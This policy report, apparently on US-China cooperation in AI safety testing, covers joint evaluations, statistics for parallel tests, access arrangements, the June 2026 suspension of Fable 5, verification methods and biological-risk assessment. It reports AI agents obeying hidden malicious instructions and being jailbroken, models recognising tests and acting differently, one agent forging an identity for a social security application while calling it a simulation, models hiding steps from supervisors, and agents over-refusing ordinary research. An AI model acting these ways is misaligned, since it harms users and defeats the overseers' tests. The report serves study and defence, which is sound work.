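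The British institute led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. British, European and Australian teams ran the same two open-weight models on two public benchmarks, first with identical settings and then changing one setting at a time. Temperature had an effect, but many other changes made little difference. Removing one of the agents' tools had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text a model could process produced almost no extra successes.

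They also found faults in the tests. A keyword search found signs of technical trouble, such as missing files or connection errors, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task gave the agents the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A more capable model might have worked around such faults, but the scores probably understate what these two models could do.

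American and Chinese teams could copy most of this procedure, because public tasks, open-weight models, a written grading guide and an identical first run don't require either side to reveal secrets. After its second exercise, the network kept the judges' verdicts from the human graders so as not to influence them. American and Chinese graders should likewise not see each other's verdicts until both have finished.

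Other parts depended on trust. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests for everyone and sent the outputs to the other members for grading. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other run its tests this way. The members also kept the models' names secret and treated the scores as less important than the methods, so the exercise posed little risk to any country's companies. The graders settled many borderline cases through discussion, such as whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Rivals would do better to settle such cases in writing before they see any answers.

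CAISI (2026) promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" even among its partners in the network. Bucknall and colleagues count joint testing by the American and British institutes as collaboration. The United States and China could start with coordination through parallel testing, with each side testing its own models by an agreed method.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models without China's help or permission. Its first major evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that agents built on this DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions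 hidden in the material they were working with.

CAISI's press release presented these results as a victory. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. That measurement may matter to American users, but Chinese officials would probably object to it, just as Americans object to ideological security in TC260's framework.

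The 2026 evaluations are more technical. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI used a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the gap between them determines the model's chance of success. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus should solve about three quarters of the tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time.

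This method gives a clear ranking, but the ranking depends on the benchmarks and on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as one released only four months earlier. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent gap in benchmark scores sounds much smaller than CAISI's eight-month gap. The two estimates concern different models, but they can also differ because one compares scores and the other compares time. Once two models both score around 90% on a test, months of progress may add only a point or two.

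Some results were good for the Chinese developers. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, though the model answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment of Kimi K3 preliminary because they ran only a few tests. CAISI published both evaluations in July, after officials had reportedly told it in June to pause publication, so the pause was evidently short or did not cover Chinese models.

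The main Chinese counterclaims in CAISI's reports are the developers' own scores. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was level with American models that were about two months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on its own private programming test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards to compare with CAISI's.

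CAISI's evidence for its main point is fairly strong. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one public test to check that it had set up the model correctly. But outsiders cannot repeat the private tests, so a Chinese reader has to trust CAISI on some of DeepSeek's weakest results, including its score on PortBench. Chinese evaluators also cannot download the leading American models to test them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against this kind of one-sided arrangement in May. CAISI's reports would therefore make a poor opening document for the dialogue, even if every figure in them is correct.

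### Models that recognize a test

A test is supposed to show how a model behaves in ordinary use, but a model may be able to tell when it is being tested. Test tasks often contain invented companies and tools that don't quite work like real ones. In the network's exercise, for example, a simulated version of the code-sharing site GitHub did not accept a common search command. Models' training data includes a great deal about AI testing, and developers train them partly on artificial tasks of this kind. A model could therefore learn to behave differently when a task looks artificial than when it looks real.

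This can make a model look better or worse than it is. A model that is careful only when observed will seem safer than it is. In the network's exercise, some agents instead carried out harmful tasks, apparently because they thought nothing was real. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while describing the work as a simulation and urging the user to act responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases for the larger model and five for the smaller one in English, or about 1% and 3% of the tasks.

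Those figures are minimums, because the testers could count only the cases in which the agent wrote something showing that it knew it was being tested. NAAIMES warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and that researchers are still working out how to measure this. The exercise also used older models, and newer ones may be better at noticing signs of a test. A report of "no awareness detected" is therefore weak evidence that a model did not recognize the test.

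Matt Sheehan included this problem in the technical exchanges he proposed. According to China Daily, he thought the best near-term result might be something "short of cooperation" but better than "unbridled competition". The problem suits that aim because each side must deal with it before it can trust its own tests, and TC260's latest framework already lists it as a risk.

The two sides could start with a simple method in which a team writes each task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one as realistic as possible, and gives both to the same model. If the model breaks the rules much more often in one version, its behavior probably depends on whether it recognizes a test. The teams could exchange this design and their overall results but should keep the realistic tasks private. If those tasks appeared online, later models might learn from them what a well-disguised test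 looks like.

### A worked example of parallel testing

Suppose the two countries want to know how often their models hide a forbidden step from a human supervisor. They agree on a pool of several thousand tasks, a prompt, a set of tools, one attempt per task and a grading guide. Each country's team will test one of its own models. "Success" means the model hides the step, so a high score is bad.

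First, both teams run the same open-weight model on the same tasks, so neither has to reveal anything about its own models. The scores should be nearly the same. If they aren't, the teams have set up or graded the test differently and should find the difference before going further.

Each team then draws 200 tasks at random from the pool. The American model succeeds in 30% of its tasks and the Chinese model in 38%. It is tempting to conclude that the Chinese model is more deceptive, but one team may simply have drawn harder tasks. To find the 95% margin of error on the difference, multiply each success rate by the matching failure rate, divide by the number of tasks, add the two results, take the square root and multiply by 1.96:

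1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 200) ≈ 0.09

The margin of error is about 9 points and the gap is 8, so the result is compatible with no difference. With 1,000 tasks each, the margin would fall to about 4 points, and the same gap would be good evidence of a real difference, probably between 4 and 12 points.

The teams have to set aside extra tasks for adjusting their prompts. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for adjustments and 20 to 30% for the final score, though a large pool needs a smaller share for adjustments. If each team used 150 of its 200 tasks for adjustments, it would have 50 left for the final score, and the margin would double to about 18 points.

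A thousand good tasks are hard to find. ExploitBench has 41, and the network's exercise on fraud and leaks had 156 in each language. The two teams can learn more from a small number of tasks if they use the same ones, because neither can then draw an easier set. Suppose both models hide the step in 52 of 200 shared tasks, only the American model does so in 8, and only the Chinese model in 24. The success rates are still 30% and 38%, but the margin of error falls to about 5 points, which makes the 8-point gap meaningful. South Korea's institute made a similar comparison between languages and found 50 cases in which a model passed a task in English but failed it in Korean, and only 9 in which the opposite happened.

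Repeating the tasks helps less. In the network's hacking tests, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off. More attempts show how consistently a model handles the chosen tasks, but they can't show how it would do on others.

These calculations don't account for differences in method. If the Chinese graders count a vague answer as hiding the step and the American graders don't, two identical models could end up 8 points apart, and testing a thousand more tasks would make the teams more confident in the wrong conclusion. The teams can check for this by exchanging 50 harmless answers, grading them separately and comparing the grades. The margin is also valid only if both sides reported what they found, which is hard to check without some access to the other side's model.

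### Signs that a comparison has failed

A large gap between the two teams' scores for the shared open-weight model is the clearest sign that their results are not comparable. If one team finds 20% and the other 35% on several hundred common tasks, their scores for their own models can't be compared either. If the teams often disagree over the exchanged answers, the graders are the likely cause.

Other problems show up in the logs. If many failures come from missing files or broken tools, the score reflects faults in the test more than the model's behavior. If a model repeatedly remarks on being in a simulation, the tasks are too artificial. The teams should repair such tasks and run them again for both models, since dropping only the tasks that hurt one side would bias the result.

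If nearly all models score close to 0%, or nearly all score close to 100%, the test can't distinguish between them. A sharp improvement only on public tasks suggests that the model was trained on them. A team that changes its settings after seeing the results, or reports only some of the agreed tests, may be trying to improve its score. The two teams can guard against this by exchanging their full plans, including the list of tests, before either starts.

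A comparison can also fail because of how its results are used, even if the testers did everything right. If a minister announces the 8-point gap as proof that his country's AI is safer, the other side will have a strong reason to send flattering numbers next time. Before the first test, the teams should agree on who may publish the results and that every published score will include its margin of error.

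## Testing each other's models without handing over the weights

An evaluator has to take a rival's test results on trust unless she can query the rival's model herself, which she can do without having the weights. Even an ordinary customer account lets her see how the product responds to the public, and developers can give testers much more access while keeping the model on their own computers.

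### Five forms of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With **black-box access**, testers can only send questions and read the answers. **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. With **white-box access**, testers can inspect the whole model, including its internal calculations, and retrain it. The table lists five practical arrangements, starting with the least burdensome for the developer.

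| Form of access | What testers can find out | What the developer reveals | What the testers reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats an ordinary user | Nothing new | Their questions |
| Interface with extra rights | What the model can do with its safeguards off | Abilities that customers never see | Their questions, including the most sensitive ones |
| Supervised testing on the developer's premises | Some of what happens inside the model | Parts of its design, and how the building is secured | Their methods and how skilled they are |
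| Neutral host | Whatever the host's equipment and rules allow | Test answers, or the model itself, to the host | Private tasks, to the host |
| Open weights | Almost anything about the model itself | The model | Nothing until they publish |

The public interface is good for testing safeguards, because a person who wants to misuse the model will meet the same ones. It is poor for measuring ability because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, the safeguards can hide how capable a model is, and limits on the number of questions may leave testers with too few results for sound statistics. The developer can also read what the testers ask, so a private set of tasks is no longer private once testers have used it on someone else's service. Anthropic, for example, keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US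 government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Extra rights can include a version of the model that never refuses, a higher question limit, or word probabilities. The probabilities make measurements more precise, but a skilled tester can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design. A version that never refuses could help a dishonest tester carry out a real attack. A developer could more safely give a rival a higher question limit and a promise not to change the version during the test. An American developer would probably refuse to show Chinese testers a model's hidden reasoning, since American agencies accuse Chinese companies of extracting it for distillation.

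Testers working on the developer's premises can examine the inside of a model without taking a copy away. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards that other industries already use for outside inspections, including escorts, reading rooms for documents and accounts that expire automatically. But inspectors who visit several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Visits between the United States and China might also require export licenses.

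A neutral host, such as a university or government institute in a third country, could hold the weights of both countries' models. Neither side would then have to trust the other's computers, but both developers would have to hand over their most valuable property, and few would agree to that for a leading closed model. The host could instead hold only the test tasks, send them to each developer's interface and score the answers, though each developer would still see the questions as they arrived. In the United States, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for secure computing between organizations, to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the test questions stay confidential. If that research succeeds, a host would need to see much less.

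Testers of an open-weight model can run it on their own machines, so its developer does not learn what they asked. They can also retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and repeat the test years later on exactly the same model. They still lack what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "outside-the-box" access, which includes access to things like the training data and the developer's own test results.

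Testers also need time. Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Since even friendly testers got so little time, a Chinese team is unlikely to get a month.

### The open-weight asymmetry

Americans can test many of the leading Chinese models without permission, including on questions that Beijing would not have agreed to. For example, CAISI examined Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and reported heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic.

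A later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, shows how much the weights matter for testing. The company released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only a selection of hacking tests, and they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, which widened the margin of error. They could still report that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Once the weights are public, any tester with enough computing power can run the missing tests.

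Chinese testers can download some American models too, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but not the strongest ones. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, and in September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies with majority Chinese ownership. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers still decide whether outsiders get access to leading systems. A Chinese evaluator therefore needs a company's permission to test these systems, which the US government can override.

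This makes an even trade hard to design. An American negotiator has little reason to give Chinese testers access to a closed model in return for a Chinese model she can download anyway. China could instead offer access before release, when American testers can't yet download the model and its developer can still fix a flaw in every copy. In return, an American developer could give Chinese testers a limited account on a closed model that is already on sale. Moonshot would take some risk by showing foreigners a model before launch, but less than a company that never publishes its weights, because anyone will be able to download the model within weeks.

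### The suspension of June 2026

Outside testers can lose access to a closed model without warning. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

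The order resulted from testing by researchers at Amazon, who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company wanted its product back on sale. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the order was justified.

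Anthropic then trained an additional filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic said CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department, particularly regarding access by foreign nationals.

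A Chinese team in the middle of a test would have lost the model for 18 days and might not have got it back. An allied team would have faced the same risk, since Anthropic's description of the order mentions no exception for allies. The British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but its British staff were also foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advised companies to consider whether they need controls to verify users' nationality. If developers adopt such controls, the government could exclude Chinese testers next time without affecting anyone else.

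The episode also gives developers a reason to avoid joint testing. If one report of a bypass can get a product taken off the market, a company may not want to invite more people to look for one. An agreement between the two governments can't prevent another such order, but it can specify what happens to a test when access ends. Both teams could stop immediately, keep their records, and treat the unfinished results as void. They could also plan to run part of the test on an open-weight model, which no government can switch off.

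### A joint exercise from agreement to report

Several people have proposed that American and Chinese teams attack each other's models, or the same models, in a controlled way. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, would start with shared incident tracking and vulnerability reporting, then move to joint red-teaming under academic or multilateral frameworks with strict protection for intellectual property (*China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, 2025). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanging red-teaming practices if the exchange was reciprocal. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ found no details of what they would be (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026), so it is unclear whether they would include a joint exercise.

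This kind of work seems to require some trust, although Castro writes that it requires only competence and coordination. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint testing may give a partner privileged access to the models and the software that tests them, and that the partner could compromise either. Written terms can replace some of the missing trust.

Suppose each team will test whether the other country's agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The American model is closed and already on sale, while the Chinese model is a few weeks from an open-weight release.

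The agreement would first set the scope of the tests, including what the testers may not do. In this case, they may plant instructions only in imitation web pages inside a sandbox, and the agents may not access the internet. The agreement would then name the exact version and settings of each model. Developers sometimes update a service without changing its name, so the testers could ask the same 20 questions every morning. A sudden change in the answers would suggest that the model had changed.

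The two sides could exclude from the tests working attacks on real software and anything to do with biological weapons, which need separate rules. Harmless substitutes are often good enough. For example, an agent that sends an invented customer's password to a stranger has failed in the same way as one that sends a real password.

A limit of 5,000 questions over ten working days would allow a reasonable test and leave little opportunity for distillation. The account should close automatically on the last day. If the testers reach the limit early or ask about unrelated subjects, the developer should be able to pause the account and demand an explanation.

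Both sides need a complete record of the questions and answers, or they will argue later about what happened. But the developer's copy reveals the testers' methods, and the testers' copy contains the model's answers. The developer could give its copy only to employees who don't train models, a form of the separation of duties that Charnock and colleagues recommend. The testers could keep theirs on a computer with no connection to any training system. Both would delete their copies on an agreed date, except for records of flaws the developer is still repairing.

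When testers find a flaw, they should report it privately to a named person at the developer. The developer may then share the report with its government. Anthropic has promised to notify American officials of significant bypasses of its safeguards. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The same rules forbid anyone to share undisclosed flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. It is unclear whether a way around a chatbot's safeguards counts as such a flaw. If it does, a Chinese tester could tell Anthropic about a flaw in Claude but could not tell CAISI, so the agreement should have testers report directly to developers.

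How long the developer gets for repairs should depend on how serious the flaw is. Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days before they publish. Anthropic replaced its filter in less than three weeks, although retraining a whole model would take longer. The company is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that scores a bypass on four points:

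- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can already do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same things. The government still treated it as urgent. Anthropic says governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. An American and a Chinese official would be even less likely to agree under pressure than an American company and its own regulator. The two teams should therefore score several invented flaws together before the exercise starts.

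The final report could give the model versions, the type of flaw, how often the attacks succeeded and whether the developer has fixed the problem. It should leave out the wording of successful attacks. Each side should have a fixed period to check the draft for secrets and the right to add a dissent, but neither should be able to block the report, because a developer could then hide an embarrassing result. If the Chinese developer can't fix a serious flaw before its planned release, it will have to choose between delaying the release and publishing a model it knows is unsafe. The agreement can't make that choice for the developer, but it can require the report to state what the developer chose.

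### A weakness is also a weapon

Joint testing could also help attackers, since a way around a model's safeguards works until the developer fixes it. Testers from either country might find a weakness in the other's model and give it to an intelligence service.

The size of this danger depends on how the testers access the model. A team that works through the developer's interface can't easily hide a successful attack, because the developer has a record of every question and answer. The developer can find the attack there and block it, even if the testers don't report it. A team with open weights leaves no such record and can keep its findings secret. But it can do that without an agreement, so canceling a joint exercise would not stop it.

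Even when testers use a model only through an interface, there is a delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. In the Fable 5 case, an attacker would have had over two weeks if the model had stayed online. Some techniques also work on several companies' models, so a fix by one developer may leave others exposed, including developers in the testers' own country. That gives both governments some interest in getting a flaw fixed instead of keeping it secret. Anyone who learns of a widely effective technique should also warn the other developers before publishing it.

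Testing with harmless substitutes, such as a fake password, reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. A technique that works only when an agent reads a certain kind of imitation web page is of little use to an attacker elsewhere. But Anthropic is most concerned about what it calls a "universal jailbreak", which unlocks a whole range of harmful behavior. Testers could find one while trying to extract a fake password, and attackers could use it to cause real harm. Testers who find one should stop and report it the same day.

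The objection is a good reason to keep hacking and biology out of a first exercise and to prefer interfaces that record what testers do. It is a weaker reason to refuse joint exercises altogether, because criminals look for the same flaws and don't report them.

### Checking results without the weights

A developer may prefer to run a test itself and send the other side only the results. Three methods can make those results harder to fake.

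The first is to fix the plan in advance with a **cryptographic hash**, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. Before the test, each team sends the other a hash of its full list of tasks, settings and scoring rules. Afterwards it reveals the file, and the other team calculates the hash again. If the hashes match, nobody has dropped a difficult task or changed the scoring after seeing the results. Each team should add a long random number to its file before hashing it, because the other side could otherwise guess a short list of tasks and check its guesses against the hash.

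A developer can also hash its weights, but outsiders can't check the hash without the weight file, which they can get only if the model is open-weight. If Moonshot had given the British and American testers a hash of Kimi K3's weights in July, they could have confirmed after the release that the public model was the one they had tested. Hashing is a mature technique, used constantly in ordinary software, but it can't show that test results are true, because a team can follow its plan and then invent the scores.

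Repeating a random sample addresses that problem. The developer first sends a complete list of results that it can no longer change. The other side then picks some at random and repeats those tests through an interface. Suppose that 5% of a large set of results are false. Each randomly chosen result has a 95% chance of being genuine, so the chance that 59 of them are all genuine is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

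If 5% of the results are false, a recheck of 59 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false result. That chance is nearly the same whether the full set contains 5,000 results or 50,000. If only 1% are false, a sample of 59 will probably miss them all, and the testers would need to recheck 299 to have the same 95% chance. But falsifying fewer results also achieves less. In the earlier example of parallel testing, someone who wanted to lower a model's rate of hiding a forbidden step from 38% to 30% would have to falsify 80 of 1,000 results, and a recheck of 36 would probably expose it.

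This calculation works only if honest tests give the same result when repeated, and tests of language models often don't. If one honest result in ten changes on a second attempt, about six of the 59 will differ even if nobody has cheated. If 5% of the results were also false, about eight would differ, and a difference of two could easily be chance. Testers can reduce the problem by fixing the model version and turning the randomness down as far as possible. They can also grade the saved answers again, which is repeatable if the scoring rules are clear, but this checks only the developer's scoring, not whether the model gave those answers. The statistics are mature because auditors have long rechecked random samples of accounts, but methods for running repeatable tests of AI agents are not yet mature.

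The developer controls the interface, so it could connect testers to a safer model than the one it sells, and even a perfect recheck would not detect this. **Attested hardware** could eventually solve this problem. A chip with this feature calculates a hash of the software and model it has loaded, then signs the hash with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. A tester who checks the signature can confirm that the answers came from the agreed model without seeing its weights.

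Companies already sell chips that can do this, mainly to protect customers' data in rented data centers. Verification between rival governments is much harder, because the developer owns the machine and can tamper with it in private. Researchers with physical access have defeated several generations of such protections. Bucknall and colleagues describe hardware verification for AI as "nascent" and say it would have to resist physical tampering. Both sides would also have to trust the manufacturer, and neither is likely to accept a signature from the other country's chips as final proof.

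Other cryptographic methods are no closer to use. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data behind it, but Charnock and colleagues say such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest trying verifiable computing on a shared research cluster, so both countries could look for weaknesses before anything important depended on it.

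For now, testers can make a cruder check on whether they have been given the same model as the public. They can ask an independent laboratory with an ordinary customer account to send the public service a few dozen of the questions they used in their own tests. If the public product breaks the rules much more often than the model the testers were given, the developer needs to explain why.

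## Assessing biological risk without spreading dangerous knowledge

An evaluator can test whether an agent leaks passwords by giving it a fake one. Harmless substitutes are harder to find in biology, because a question that shows whether a model could help someone make a weapon can itself be a useful hint. An attacker can learn from a good set of questions which steps matter, and a rival government can learn which diseases the question writers worry about and how much their country's scientists know.

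Biosecurity is still the clearest interest the two countries share, since a contagious disease created with an AI model's help would cross borders whichever country had built the model. After the May summit, Christine Wormuth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, argued that biosecurity should be high on the agenda for the AI talks. In September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from combining AI with biology.

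### Knowledge, practical help and refusals

Biological assessments measure three things. Knowledge tests work like exams and are cheap to run, but a model that passes one may still be poor at teaching people. Studies of **uplift** measure how much better people with access to a model perform a task than people without it. Refusal tests measure how often a model declines dangerous requests.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared 32 models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused and how often the researchers' computer checks indicated that its output had a hazardous function. Models that refused more than 90% of requests rarely produced anything hazardous. Among the rest, biological ability predicted danger much better than the refusal rate did. A knowledgeable model that refuses half of all requests may therefore be more dangerous than one that refuses nothing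 but knows little biology.

### The largest uplift trial

The best public evidence on uplift comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that researchers work with routinely. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

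Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. A difference of one person could easily be chance, so the trial gives no evidence that AI helped novices finish. It is also only weak evidence that AI didn't help, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected (about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

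Partial progress was more informative. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate disadvantage, no effect, and more than double the chance of success. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, which makes it less convincing than a planned analysis. The evidence suggests that these models probably gave novices modest help, and that a very large effect on a typical task was unlikely.

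Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Much laboratory skill is physical, and video can demonstrate techniques that are hard to convey in text.

Officials should not quote these figures as the risk from AI today, because the newest model in the trial was from August 2025 and participants did most of their work with older ones. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the American biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reports that newer models have become more useful for solving problems in the laboratory. Agents can also now run specialized biological software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that this could open new routes to misuse. The figures could also overstate the risk, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have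 to obtain.

No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, and a conclusive one would have to be much larger. Suppose 6.6% of people finish without AI and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2%. The standard formula adds the two success rates, each multiplied by its failure rate, divides by the square of the difference, and multiplies by 7.85:

7.85 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 318

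Such a trial would need about 640 people in two groups, more than four times as many as in 2025. American and Chinese teams could each recruit half, use the same open-weight model and the same harmless tasks, and exchange only the counts. Hong and colleagues had a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts approve publication, and a joint trial would need such a board in each country.

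### How often models refuse

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse the right questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions. Of these, 249 concern catastrophic dangers, which a model should refuse to discuss with ordinary users. Another 149 concern research that has legitimate uses but serious potential for misuse, and a model should answer these only for verified scientists. The other 144 are harmless, though some sound alarming, and a model should answer them all.

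Marshall and colleagues also run a public tracker of how often leading models refuse the dangerous questions and answer the harmless ones. They write that some models freely give out high-risk information, while others refuse harmless scientific questions.

These differences weaken the stricter models' safeguards, because a user can take a refused question to another model. Marshall and colleagues call this "safeguard arbitrage" and suggest a common minimum for all developers. This problem is one of the better arguments for cooperation, since an American company's refusals achieve much less if a free Chinese model will answer the same questions, and vice versa.

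A high refusal rate isn't always good, however. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents two kinds of task, ordinary research and work that concealed a biological hazard. Individual agents refused from 7% to 74% of the ordinary tasks and from 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every agent refused ordinary work more often than hazardous work, perhaps because the ordinary requests contained more words that set off the filters. If the two governments exchanged only refusal rates for dangerous requests, a developer could get a perfect score by blocking all biology requests. The governments should always exchange the rate for harmless requests as well.

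### Where each country draws the line

A test result leads to action only if someone has decided beforehand what score is too high. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), American developers largely agree that a model is dangerous when it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time a low-skilled attacker would need. The leading Chinese counterpart is the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

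| Framework | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": helps people with basic training create known biological threats | "Critical": helps experts create new and highly dangerous ones |
| Anthropic | Helps people with basic technical training pursue known weapons | Helps experts pursue novel weapons |
| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold: the model is getting close to the critical level | Critical level: the model could add substantially to severe harm |
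| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yellow line: early warning that calls for stronger safeguards | Red line: unacceptable outcome that calls for suspending release |

By mid-2026, the American companies were treating their best models as at or near the lower level. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic applied strict safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with basic training, but judged that it had not reached the higher level. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached its alert threshold but not the critical level. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models from several developers for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Many combined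 dangerous knowledge with weak safeguards.

The levels in these findings don't match, even though the findings look alike. A yellow line is a warning, like Google DeepMind's alert threshold, while OpenAI's "High" already describes a dangerous ability. An American negotiator who treated "yellow" and "High" as equivalent would overestimate how worried Chinese evaluators are.

The frameworks also differ in which factors they use to judge risk. American thresholds mostly concern what the model adds to an attacker's abilities. The Chinese approach also includes how well society could withstand an attack, so the same model could be acceptable in a country with good disease surveillance and unacceptable in one without it. This is sensible for a service that operates in one country, but people everywhere can download an open-weight model, so its developer would have to consider the least prepared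 country the model could reach.

Both approaches overlook some threats. An article in TIME criticizes developers for concentrating on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglecting states and organized groups. That criticism is fair if the thresholds are meant to defend against every threat, but the narrow focus is convenient for these talks because the two governments can discuss what a lone amateur might do without either having to describe its own military research.

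They are unlikely to agree on a number. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive common thresholds from the harm a model would be expected to cause in a year:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If a model multiplied an attack's chance of success by 1.4, the trial's estimate for a single laboratory task, and changed nothing else, expected harm would rise by 40%. At the ends of the trial's interval, it would fall by 26% or rise by 162%. If the model also doubled the number of people who tried, the central estimate would be a rise of 180%. Nobody has good figures for how many people try, and success at one task is a poor predictor of success in a whole attack. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the biological evidence is too limited to support a common figure, although they could produce a rough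 one for hacking. The two governments could still agree on the wording of a threshold and on which evidence counts.

### When anyone can remove the safeguards

A refusal rate applies only to the model as its developer released it. An attacker can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, then share the altered copy with people who could not have retrained it themselves. An American official could therefore reasonably question how much a good refusal score for a Chinese open-weight model shows about its risk.

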